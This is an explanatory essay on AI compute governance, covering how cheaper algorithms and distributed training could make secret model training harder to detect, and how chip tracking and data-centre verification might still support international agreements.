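Better algorithms could make large training runs less useful as a warning sign. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 32,000 chips today and that the requirement halves every year. After five years it would take 1,000, and many more organisations could train one. A government could monitor smaller and smaller runs, but it would have to inspect more sites and see more of their confidential information. The newest models might still need enormous data centres, so inspectors could probably keep monitoring the most advanced training even as older capabilities spread to places they could not monitor.

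Distributed training, which divides the work among several locations, would make a training run easier to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could divide a run among cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole. The computers used to train INTELLECT-1 over the internet needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, which leaves a much fainter pattern of traffic than constant communication.

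Training a large model secretly across many sites would still be hard. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a strict regime that limits each hidden site to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A run that needed 32,000 of these chips would then require 2,000 sites, while one that needed 1,000 would require only 63. Home internet connections are also thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. But the later stages of training, which adapt a model to particular tasks, are easier to distribute than the first stage, so someone who already had a capable model would face fewer obstacles.

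*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because finding secret data centres looks difficult. This would work better for chips that have not been sold yet than for the millions already in use. Harack and colleagues thought that states could verify rules on data centres, even assuming that distributed training would work well and algorithms would improve quickly. Their plan would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, which makes it much more expensive and intrusive.

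If training became cheaper and more scattered, limits on it would therefore become less like those on nuclear weapons and more like those on biological weapons, where small laboratories can do dangerous work. Securing model weights would also matter less, because a state that could train its own model would have less reason to steal one. Limits on use would hardly change, since they already depend on knowing what the customer is doing.
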